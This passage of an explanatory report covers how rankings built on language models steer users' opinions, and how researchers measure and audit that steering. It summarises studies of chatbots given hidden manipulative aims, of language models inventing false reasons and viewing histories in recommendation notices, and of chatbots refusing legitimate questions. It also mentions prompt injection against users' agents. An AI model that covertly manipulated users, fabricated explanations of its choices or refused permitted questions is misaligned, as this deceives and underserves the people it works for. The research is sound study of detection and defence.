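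Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the test just before the British election of 2015. Their 3,600 participants, mostly Americans, read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said which they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine, where everyone could open the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages favouring Cameron first, another saw the pages favouring Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. Afterwards everyone chose a candidate again.

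The researchers measured the effect as

shift = (x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people in the two biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before the search, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. In the version without any warning, the shift was 39.0 per cent. This does not mean that 39 per cent of people changed their minds. If 400 of 800 people support a candidate at first, a rise of 39 per cent brings the number to 556. That is a net gain of 156 people, or 19.5 per cent of the group.

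The order of videos may matter as much. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* used an imitation of YouTube and found a shift of 51.5 per cent between two Australian candidates.

The effect extends beyond elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on the subject they would search for. The shifts were 25.0 per cent on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9 per cent on fracking, and 17.8 per cent on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The 25.0 per cent shift on artificial intelligence means that the number of people choosing the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, a net gain of 31.

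These are big changes for 15 minutes of reading, but the conditions strongly favoured a large effect. Most participants in the British test were choosing between foreign politicians, and the mock search engine was their main source of information. They answered immediately after reading, with no chance to talk to friends or see the other side's advertisements. Epstein and Li cite 15 papers that fully or partly replicated the effect, but at least eight of them come from Epstein's own group.

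### Why the results differ

The four main experiments changed different things and measured them over very different periods.

| Study | What changed | For how long | Behaviour | Opinions and feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 3 months | Much less time on the platforms | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | About 7 weeks | More use of X, more conservative accounts followed | Small shift on policy and news, none on parties |
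| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved or added | 7 days | No significant change | About 2 points out of 100 |
| Epstein and colleagues | One-sided search order | Up to 15 minutes | Clicks concentrated near the top | 39% more votes for the favoured candidate |

A changed ranking usually affects behaviour more clearly than beliefs because its effect on behaviour is more direct. People can only click on or like something they see, and a platform records every click. For their beliefs to change, they must also read the post and find it convincing, and researchers must then detect the change in survey answers that vary for many other reasons. Even leaving a platform entirely may only slightly change what people report about themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that people who left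 Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election scored 0.060 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness.

The strength of people's existing opinions probably explains much of the rest. In the 2023 experiment on X, party loyalty, which often goes back decades, did not change, while opinions about current news changed a little. In the search tests, people knew little about the candidates and their preferences changed a lot. Many everyday choices, such as which moisturiser to buy, are more like the search tests than a presidential election. Rankings may therefore influence purchases more than the feed experiments suggest, but none of the four experiments measured purchases.

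A chronological feed is also a crude change. On Facebook it increased untrustworthy content and reduced uncivil content, which could have had opposite effects on people's attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues targeted one specific kind of post, and their first experiment reduced people's exposure to it by 91 per cent. Politics made up about 32 per cent of the posts their participants viewed. According to Iyer, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. The first figure uses a much broader definition of politics, but participants in the X experiment probably did see more political content.

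The largest changes appeared in the 15-minute search tests, not in the longer experiments. This is partly because participants in the search tests gave their opinions straight after reading, before anything else could influence them. But some effects, such as those that work through newly followed accounts, may need a long time to build up. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues suggested that even three months might have been too short. People use these platforms for years, but none of the experiments lasted that long.

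Finally, these experiments left almost everyone else's feed unchanged. Like A/B tests, they can't fully separate the two groups, as Pappalardo and colleagues note. Suppose a ranking that favours hostile posts makes each reader 0.02 standard deviations more hostile directly, and another 0.10 more hostile by making their friends, newspapers and politicians more hostile. If researchers replace the ranking for only a few thousand people, they would measure the 0.02 but miss most of the 0.10, because the old ranking would still influence those people's friends, newspapers and politicians.

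| | Effect of own feed | Effect of everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ranking | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gets a different feed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the experiment measures a difference of 0.02, although replacing the ranking for everyone would eventually reduce hostility by 0.12. Nobody knows how large the indirect effect is on a real platform. It could be close to zero, or even go in the opposite direction if hostile posts put some people off politics. But a small effect from changing individual feeds doesn't rule out a larger one from changing a ranking that a whole country uses.

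### What participants noticed

Some of these experiments can't be used to measure whether people notice a changed ranking. Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, told participants which feed to use. Piccardi and colleagues did not reveal who was getting a reordered feed, and afterwards they asked everyone an open question about whether the browser extension had affected their experience on X.

Overall, 74.2 per cent said they had noticed no effect. This includes the control groups, which had no reordering to notice, so the figure means little without a comparison between groups.

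| | Reordered feed | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 73.4% noticed nothing | 76.4% noticed nothing |
| More hostile posts | 72.9% noticed nothing | 73.7% noticed nothing |

At most about three more people in a hundred seem to have reported an effect because of the reordering, and that difference may be due to chance. Some people said X seemed better organised or showed more politics, but the reports of more politics were spread evenly across the groups. The researchers also trained a program to predict from people's answers whether their feed had been reordered, and it did about as well as chance. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking".

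Because the question asked about the extension, it may have missed people who noticed a change in their feed but didn't connect it to the extension. A person who found X unusually calm that week could have put it down to the news and answered no. That person still would not have known that someone had moved 85 hostile posts a day out of the way. The influence was covert because people had no easy way to find out without the original feed to compare.

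In the search experiments, Epstein and colleagues asked people whether anything about the results had bothered them. They counted someone as aware of the bias if the answer included a word such as "biased" or "slanted". They did not ask about bias directly because that might have prompted people to say yes. They also tested two kinds of warning, a banner naming the candidate the results favoured and a label on each result showing which candidate it favoured.

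| Warning | Showed awareness | Shift overall | Shift among aware people | Shift among others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 39.0% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 21.5% | 22.1% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and labels | 23.4% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

The 8.1 per cent figure is almost certainly too low. Even when the banner told people that the results were biased, only about a fifth of them mentioned it afterwards. Many of the others must have seen the banner but not been bothered by it, or used different words. Epstein and Li report 38.2 per cent in their test about artificial intelligence, although they used a similar ordering and a similarly indirect question. The rate clearly depends on details such as the topic, the wording of the question and how researchers classify the answers. Deliberately disguising the bias can also lower the rate. In one of the 2015 experiments, Epstein and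 Robertson disguised it so well that nobody showed any awareness of it.

A little evidence also comes from real websites. Epstein and colleagues cite an audit of the hotel-booking site Booking.com in which 8.1 per cent of users showed awareness of a bias in its rating system.

Noticing the bias didn't protect people who had received no warning. Those who noticed it shifted towards the favoured candidate by 67.9 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for those who showed no awareness. Epstein and Li suggest that people may trust computers too much to discount a ranking even when they can see its slant. A simpler possibility is that people who read the top results carefully were more likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. The group who noticed it was also small.

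The warnings were assigned at random, unlike awareness, so we can be more confident that they caused the smaller shifts. But they may not have worked mainly by making people consciously suspicious, since with the most detailed warning, people who mentioned the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. People given this warning also opened more of the lower-ranked pages, which made the other candidate's case. Some of the effect still remained, and only alternating the results between the two candidates prevented it. Klenk's example of Marianne, who understands how her feed provokes her and still comes away angrier, is therefore plausible.

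Steering in a chatbot's recommendations may be easier to spot, since the chatbot has to put its suggestions into words. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily recognised an obvious bias or a commercial agenda but often accepted flattery and long-winded answers as normal. Most resisted the tactics they saw as deceptive, though a smaller group accepted or even preferred some for their comfort or convenience. Real users would probably recognise less, because they don't get a neutral answer to compare with.

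Subtler tactics can also be more effective. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on website design in which subtle tricks more than doubled the number of people who signed up for a dubious service, while more aggressive tricks provoked a backlash.

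## What users are told and what they can control

People could hardly tell when a language model reordered their X feeds, because they had no second feed for comparison. Every user of a ranked feed is in the same position. Suppose two rankers each choose 20 posts from the same 1,000 candidates, and 15 posts appear in both lists. Someone who gets the first list sees 20 ordinary posts and can't tell from them which five the other ranker would have shown instead, or which 980 were left out.

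Users can't easily detect a language model's influence on their feed, even if they look closely. A friend's feed differs because the friend has a different history, and a user's own feed changes within an hour as new posts arrive. Only the platform can produce the same feed with and without the model's influence. Search is a little easier to check because anyone can type the same query into another search engine.

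### Explanations

A notice headed "Why am I seeing this?" typically gives one or two reasons, such as following the author or having watched similar videos. These reasons can be true but leave out most of the cause. In the earlier example, post B ranked above post A because a reply counted ten times as much as a like. "You often reply to posts like this" would be an accurate notice for B, but the user would learn nothing about the extra weight on replies or about post A.

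Wang and colleagues count longer and friendlier notices among the opportunities that language models bring. But language models also make it easy to produce a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Suppose the ranker picks an item, and a language model then writes a sentence connecting the item to the person. The model receives the item's title and the person's history, but not the ranker's scores. If a hiking video is in the feed because it helps to sell boots, the model still writes about the person's love of the outdoors.

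An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the recommendation. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* uses the term "faithfulness gap" for plausible explanations that mainly rationalise a choice already made.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) studied a recommender whose real reasons are on record, as paths through a network of facts about films. One user had watched *Interstellar*, and the path led from there to *Dark Water* because the network lists both as dramas. A language model then wrote explanations for 989 recommendations under 18 different prompts, some of which included the path. When a prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models.

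The researchers showed explanations from five of the prompts to 216 people, who rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as how well they clarified the recommendation and how convincing they were.

| What the prompt contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No facts about the user or the system, but instructions to write for a layperson and increase transparency | 3.63 |
| Viewing history, with the same instructions | 3.57 |
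| Viewing history, with an instruction to write for a layperson | 3.49 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 |
| The real path | 3.12 |

Participants rated the path-based explanations, which were based on the real reason, lowest. This may be partly because those explanations were short, averaging one sentence of about 28 words, and people generally preferred longer, denser texts. Participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, and they might have noticed an invented history more easily if it had been their own. Fourteen language models also rated the path-based explanations lowest, so a company that used such a model to choose its notices might discard the accurate ones.

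*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that choosing the items itself doesn't make a language model reranker better able to explain them, because it generates its explanation by the same process as its choice, with no extra information about how it chose.

Rastogi tested this on factual questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026). Small open models picked one of several candidates, then named a rival they had ruled out and a fact supposedly missing from its profile. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints named a fact that the profile did contain. Where the fact was really missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it, asked again, and compared the result with the result of adding an irrelevant sentence.

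When three models chose among four candidates, the stated reason seemed to matter. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rival, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six candidates. In the six-candidate test, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the rival the model had named than on a candidate it hadn't mentioned. A changed choice is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

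Researchers are trying to tie explanations more closely to the ranking. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) starts from edits to a person's history that would change the recommendation. These sets of edits are often too long to read, so a language model summarises them. A faithful explanation can still be incomplete, because a person's history is only one of the things that determine a feed.

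A platform could also report how much its own rules contributed to a post's score. For the paying subscriber in the earlier example, the notice could state that the post scored 0.40 with the boost and would have scored 0.10 without it. This is simple to calculate for a multiplier written in code, but much harder for a preference that a language model picked up in training, because there is no ready-made copy of the model without that preference to compare against.

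### Controls

In 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, a tool that uses AI to summarise the interests it has inferred about a person and lets them adjust their Reels recommendations, as Pagan and colleagues describe. It reached the main feed in June 2026. People still couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that further experiments also left out some of users' biggest requests.

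Facebook offers a similar list and lets users add or remove topics. Since October they can also do this by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). A newly added topic gets extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Such a list of topics makes the system more open. A viewer whom a model had wrongly labelled a fan of art-house films could find the mistake and delete it. But someone who asks for less politics can't tell from the list whether the remaining political posts lean one way, whether a label for tone moved them up, or how much weight the formula gives the request relative to everything else.

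Bluesky's Attie builds a feed from a person's written description. Bonsai, a research system tested with Bluesky users, lets people refine the description as they go. These descriptions are easy to read and edit, but the biases of the model that interprets them also affect the feed.

#### How CTRL-Rec works

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, cite research showing that people rarely use older controls such as "See less often" buttons, and that these are often ineffective. Their own system adds a written request to the usual scoring formula:

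score = usual score + w × v

Here v is an estimate of how well an item fits the request, and w is the request's weight. CTRL-Rec does most of the computation in advance, because having a large language model judge every item for every request would be far too slow.

1. A language model writes requests that film viewers might make, from one-off wishes to standing rules.
2. Another language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit these requests. The researchers collected 220,000 such examples.
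3. They train two embedding models on the scores, one for requests and one for films. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding up the results gives an estimate of v.
4. The system calculates and stores the embeddings of all the films.
5. When someone types a request, the system calculates one new embedding, compares it with the stored ones and combines the result with the usual ranking.

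The last step is fast enough to use in candidate retrieval, so a request can bring in items that would otherwise never have reached the ranker.

The control changes the order of posts only if the weight w is large enough. Suppose a person asks for fewer arguments, and v is 0.9 for post A and 0.3 for post B, whose usual scores are 0.10 and 0.20. If w is 0.1, adding w times v to the usual scores gives A 0.19 and B 0.23, so B still ranks higher. A overtakes B only when w is above one sixth. A platform could therefore confirm the request but give it too little weight to change the order. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set the weight themselves.

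In the user study, 19 people from the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with CTRL-Rec and eight without it. They could filter by genre and decade in both sessions. The researchers gave the request a very high weight, 0.995, and combined the films' positions in the two rankings rather than their scores, because this worked better.

| | With CTRL-Rec | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
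| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Recommended films already watched | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. In a separate simulation, a language model typed requests to make one person's recommendations resemble another's. CTRL-Rec closed roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the gap left by the filters' best result.

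These results are encouraging for films, but the participants were enthusiasts choosing among mostly well-known titles. Nineteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of engagement, and a half-hour session can't show whether anyone would keep using the control. CTRL-Rec also learns from a language model's judgements in step 2. If someone asks for respectful posts, the result depends on what that model classifies as respectful, and the person never sees the posts it misjudged.

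### Agents that work for the user

Instagram and Facebook decide what a request made through their controls can change. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024), Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues propose that a language-model agent, rather than the platform, do the ranking. The agent would collect posts from several platforms, blogs and mailing lists, and arrange them according to a written statement of what its user wants.

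One argument is that language models could let small companies, or even individuals, run good recommenders. Current recommenders learn what an item is like from how large numbers of people react to it, so the company with the most users has the best ranker. Outside services that tried to offer alternative rankings have largely stalled because platforms don't share their data on these reactions. A language model can judge an item from its content, so it needs far less data about user behaviour.

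Lazar and colleagues also expect such an agent to better serve people's considered preferences, meaning what they would choose with enough information, more options and more self-control. Clicks, by contrast, record what people did in the moment. Users could ask the agent why it chose something, correct its description of them or overrule it.

The researchers answer several objections. Language models are expensive to run, but costs are falling. Finding candidate items may require a central index, which could concentrate power again, but that index wouldn't need to do everything a platform does now. Many people prefer a feed that takes no effort, and the researchers' only answer to this is careful design. They don't present a finished system, and they accept that only building and testing one would settle these questions.

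A harder objection is that the agent would itself be an influence its user can't see. It would hold a detailed description of the user, and an outsider could hijack it by prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent processes. The company supplying the agent could also use it to control people more finely than a feed allows. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, but consider the security threat "not clearly worse than today's status quo". They also concede that an agent's written reasoning doesn't perfectly reflect how it reaches its decisions.

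If people replaced a platform's ranker with an agent of their choice, they could give agents from two companies the same posts and written preferences and see where the choices differ, which nobody can do with Instagram's ranker. The replacement would not remove a language model's bias toward famous brands or polished prose, and the comparison would miss any bias that the two models share. The comparison would also do little good if most people used an agent supplied by a platform, such as Meta's Muse.

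### Warnings

Telling people about an influence as it happens can protect them, at least in a chatbot conversation. Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also tagged manipulative replies, and users could open a tagged reply to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

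Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved towards the chatbot's objective by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

People with DISARM also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, but their intention to follow its advice changed less. Even with the warnings, about 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

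The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the DISARM interface received that plan, which a real product would not have. When two researchers labeled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether such warnings would discourage people from following good advice.

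A feed is harder to label than a conversation because the influence may lie entirely in which posts appear and in what order. Every post may be honest, so there may be no sentence to highlight. The search experiments are a closer parallel, and in them warnings that named the favoured candidate reduced the shift in votes. A platform would have to know what its own ranking favoured before it could give a similar warning.

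### What European law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering items must let users switch between them easily from the place where the items appear. Small companies are generally exempt.

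This duty concerns the system as a whole, so a platform can meet it without explaining any particular recommendation. The platform could list "how likely you are to reply" as a main parameter both before and after it started using a language model to make that prediction, even if everyone's feed changed. The article doesn't make clear whether editing a labelling prompt would require a new description.

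Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option in each of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed is the obvious choice, but a language model that ranked posts identically for everyone, under the instruction "informative posts first", might also qualify. Pagan and colleagues' audit found political tilts in rankings of that kind. Article 40 separately allows for outside scrutiny by giving approved researchers access to platform data.

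The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, requires all of the following:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
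3. This causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

An ordinary feed could fall outside the ban at any of these points. Users can see its posts, though not the reasons for their order, and aiming for engagement is not obviously a manipulative technique. The words "or effect" mean that a company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour. But somebody would still have to prove that a person would have decided differently under another ranking, and users lack that comparison. It would also be hard to argue that a shift of two points in warmth towards the other party significantly harmed any one person, even if it affected millions.

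The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Their examples of persuasion include personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. Whether a recommender fits this example depends on what counts as transparent and on whether its controls work. Users can't tell by looking at a request box whether it changes the feed or has almost no weight in the formula.

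The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law aimed at problems such as manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year. Platforms would have no new duties under it until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text and it began to apply.

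## Detecting influence from outside the platform

Users have only their own feed to look at, but researchers can build a comparison by running artificial accounts, collecting real people's records or measuring how far public posts travel. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited X's published code, point out that such methods can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why. This is a serious limitation for studying the influence of language models, because a tilt towards angry posts could come from a model's labels, the weight given to replies or users' own clicks, and the feed might look the same in all three cases.

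### Artificial accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. These accounts used to follow fixed scripts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-4o to operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, with an age, a home city and a political outlook based on survey data. The model decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both the ranked and the chronological feed.

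| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Relative change in ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% |

Toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 per cent of the feed. Their share rose by 80 per cent for left-leaning accounts and did not change significantly for right-leaning accounts.

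An older system produced this pattern, since X brought Grok into moderation, annotation and ranking in 2025, according to Bekavac and Mayer. Someone who got the same results today might well attribute them to Grok. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either, because the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Artificial accounts are most useful for testing how a platform responds to something researchers control. Morosini and colleagues gave accounts with the same persona different birth dates, names or locations. On average this made little difference, but the effects varied between personas. Researchers can't test a language model this way, because no account setting turns it off.

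The accounts are also new, and a ranker may treat long-standing users differently. PsyPost reports that Zaki, a researcher on a similar audit of TikTok during the 2024 election, stressed this limit and said the study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent".

### Donated histories

In data donation, people ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it to researchers. European data protection law gives them a right to this data, though *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) notes that the copy includes only parts of their past activity.

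The Washington Post analysed six months of logs from more than 1,100 TikTok users. The For You feed, which TikTok's ranker fills, supplied about 90 per cent of the videos they watched, according to Particle.news' *Washington Post Study*. TikTok's files left out how long people watched and which videos they marked "not interested". Videos also disappear. For *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), 100 TikTok users donated their histories, but the researchers could recover details for only about 70 per cent of the videos in each history. If extreme videos disappear more often than others, an old feed will look less extreme than it was.

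Donated histories can go back to a time before anyone planned an audit, which is a big advantage. A researcher who learned in October 2026 that Facebook had moved to generative retrieval could still ask people for their records from the spring. These might show that feeds changed when the new system arrived. But a history doesn't include rejected candidates or show which component chose each video, so researchers can't use it to separate a language model's effect from the effects of other changes made in the same months.

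### Browser extensions

A browser extension can record exactly what a platform sends to someone's screen, and can reorder it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended Piccardi and colleagues' method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. All five used classifiers built on language models. One replaced posts about politics and social issues with posts that a model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

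Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

Random assignment lets the researchers attribute these differences to the new rankings. But the extension starts from the 30 to 50 items that the platform has already chosen, so researchers can use it to add their own language model but not to remove the platform's. It also doesn't work in mobile apps. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 3,739 answered the last survey, although Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed.

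### Scraping public counts

Researchers can also scrape, or automatically collect, public figures such as view counts. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) did this in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* to test the accusation that TikTok quietly hides one side's political videos. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, for a total of 556,946 observations.

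Ibrahim and Girmay found no significant difference in reach when they compared accounts. When they compared all the hourly figures, one side seemed to get less reach, and a gap that large would turn up by chance less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ attempts if there were no real difference. But that calculation treats the hourly figures as independent, and a video's view count is almost the same from one hour to the next. The 173,050 observations of videos on the disputed topics held about as much information as 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts.

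When the accounts were assigned to political sides at random, so that no real effect could exist, the hourly comparison still showed a significant effect 95 per cent of the time.

View counts are a poor way to identify a language model's influence, because they combine how widely a platform showed a video with how people reacted to it. Differences between accounts also make this influence harder to identify. The typical pro-Palestinian account in the study had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and most of these accounts' posts were in Arabic.

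### Before and after a known change

On 22 January 2026 a group led by American investors took over TikTok's US business, and users soon complained that political videos were disappearing. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) compared posts and views before and after the takeover. Views of videos about immigration raids collapsed on 25 January, but so did views of videos about recipes and the Oscars. A data-centre outage that day explains this better than censorship does. If the study had looked only at political videos, the drop could have been mistaken for proof of political suppression.

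The researchers could not rule out smaller changes to TikTok's recommender. One of them, Benjamin Guinaudeau, said that without more data it was "nearly impossible to detect subtle changes" (Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026)). TikTok said it had not changed the algorithm.

Of the outside methods, this method comes closest to testing a platform's own language model, because companies sometimes announce when they introduce one. But they often change several things at once. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* notes that the weights X published in August 2026 put a predicted reply at 5.0, down from 13.5 in the older system. If X introduced a new Grok label at about the same time, a fall in argumentative posts could come from either change. The publication date may also differ from the day the new weights took effect.

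### Small effects

Outsiders usually have far fewer people to study than a platform does. The earlier rule of thumb for the size of a test is a rounded form of

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. An effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, and an effect of 0.02 requires 39,200.

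Morosini and colleagues had 20 accounts for each combination of persona and profile change. Solving the formula for effect size shows that a simple comparison with 20 accounts per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.89 standard deviations or more, which is very large for this field. The team presents its results for single personas as exploratory.

Measuring the same people before and after can greatly reduce the number of people a study needs, because it removes lasting differences between them. If r is the correlation between the two measurements, comparing each person's change multiplies the required number by 2(1 − r). Detecting an effect of 0.03 would normally require about 17,400 people per group, but with a correlation of 0.9 it would require about 3,500. Stray and colleagues compared changes over time, which helps explain how they detected such a small effect with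 2,729 people in the control group.

Null results also need careful reading, because a study can miss a small effect. Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out only gaps so large that an account on one side would have greater reach than an account on the other about 75 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 55 per cent, their study would probably have missed it.

### Rare steering and false alarms

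Suppose a platform steers 1 per cent of feeds, and an auditor has a detector that catches 90 per cent of steered feeds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 feeds, 100 are steered and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary feeds. Only

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 per cent

of its alarms are right. Even to make half of them right, the auditor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

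The auditor might still learn that steering exists without knowing which feeds it affects. The detector flags 5.85 per cent of feeds on this platform but would flag 5 per cent if there were no steering. Detecting that difference would take about 11,000 feeds from the platform and another 11,000 known to be free of steering, which nobody outside the company has.

#### Hidden intentions in chatbots

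*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studies this problem in chatbots. It describes ten kinds of hidden intentions, which it defines as covert agendas in a model's answers that can steer what people believe or do, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately. The last column of the table addresses whether a ranking could have a similar effect without changing the text of any post.

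| Hidden intention | In a chatbot's answer | Through selection and order |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedging that avoids any clear claim | No |
| Authority bias | Unjustified claims of expertise | Partly, by favouring posts that sound expert |
| Safetyism | Refusing legitimate questions | Yes, by burying the subject |
| Simulated consensus | "Most people think" | Yes, by showing mostly one view |
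| Unsafe coding practices | Insecure code | Partly, by favouring bad examples |
| Commercial manipulation | Undisclosed promotion | Yes |
| Political manipulation | One-sided framing | Yes |
| Selective personalisation | Echoing the user's beliefs | Yes, by choosing posts that agree |
| Emotional manipulation | Fear, guilt or false intimacy | Partly, by favouring posts that use them |
| Disinformation and bias | Confident falsehoods | Partly, by favouring posts that contain them |

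For each category, the researchers first tried five prompts on three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one answer with the behaviour in question. This shows that such answers occur, but not how often, because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce them.

The researchers then built a test set of 4,000 prompts and had two small models answer them, with instructions to display one of the ten behaviours openly in half of the answers. Simple classifiers trained on examples often failed when the same tactic appeared in a new context. Language models acting as judges did better, especially when told which tactic to look for.

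| Judge | Told which tactic | Given all ten definitions | Given no definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Missed 12%, false alarms 10% | Missed 9%, false alarms 29% | Missed 20%, false alarms 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Missed 18%, false alarms 11% | Missed 18%, false alarms 21% | Missed 27%, false alarms 10% |
| o3 | Missed 22%, false alarms 10% | Missed 33%, false alarms 13% | Missed 52%, false alarms 3% |
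| Claude Opus 4 | Missed 7%, false alarms 15% | Not reported | Missed 2%, false alarms 66% |

When given no definitions, o3 missed half the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Newer judges may make fewer errors, although GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than GPT-4.1.

These rates come from a test in which half the answers were manipulative. If only 1 per cent were manipulative, about 7 per cent of the alarms GPT-5.4 raised without definitions would be right. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that auditors can't yet reliably enforce bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, by detecting manipulation in a model's answers.

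The arithmetic of false alarms also applies to feeds, but the error rates in the table don't, because the judges examined the text of a single answer and every post in a steered feed may be honest and harmless. A tilt of five percentage points is one post in a feed of 20, so it can only show up across many feeds. Auditors would also have to decide what share of posts on each side is normal. Srivastav and colleagues face the same difficulty with chatbots, because nobody has defined what an answer free of manipulation should look like in real use. In their test they could compare manipulative answers with clean ones from the same model, but only the platform can make that comparison for a feed.

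### A system that keeps changing

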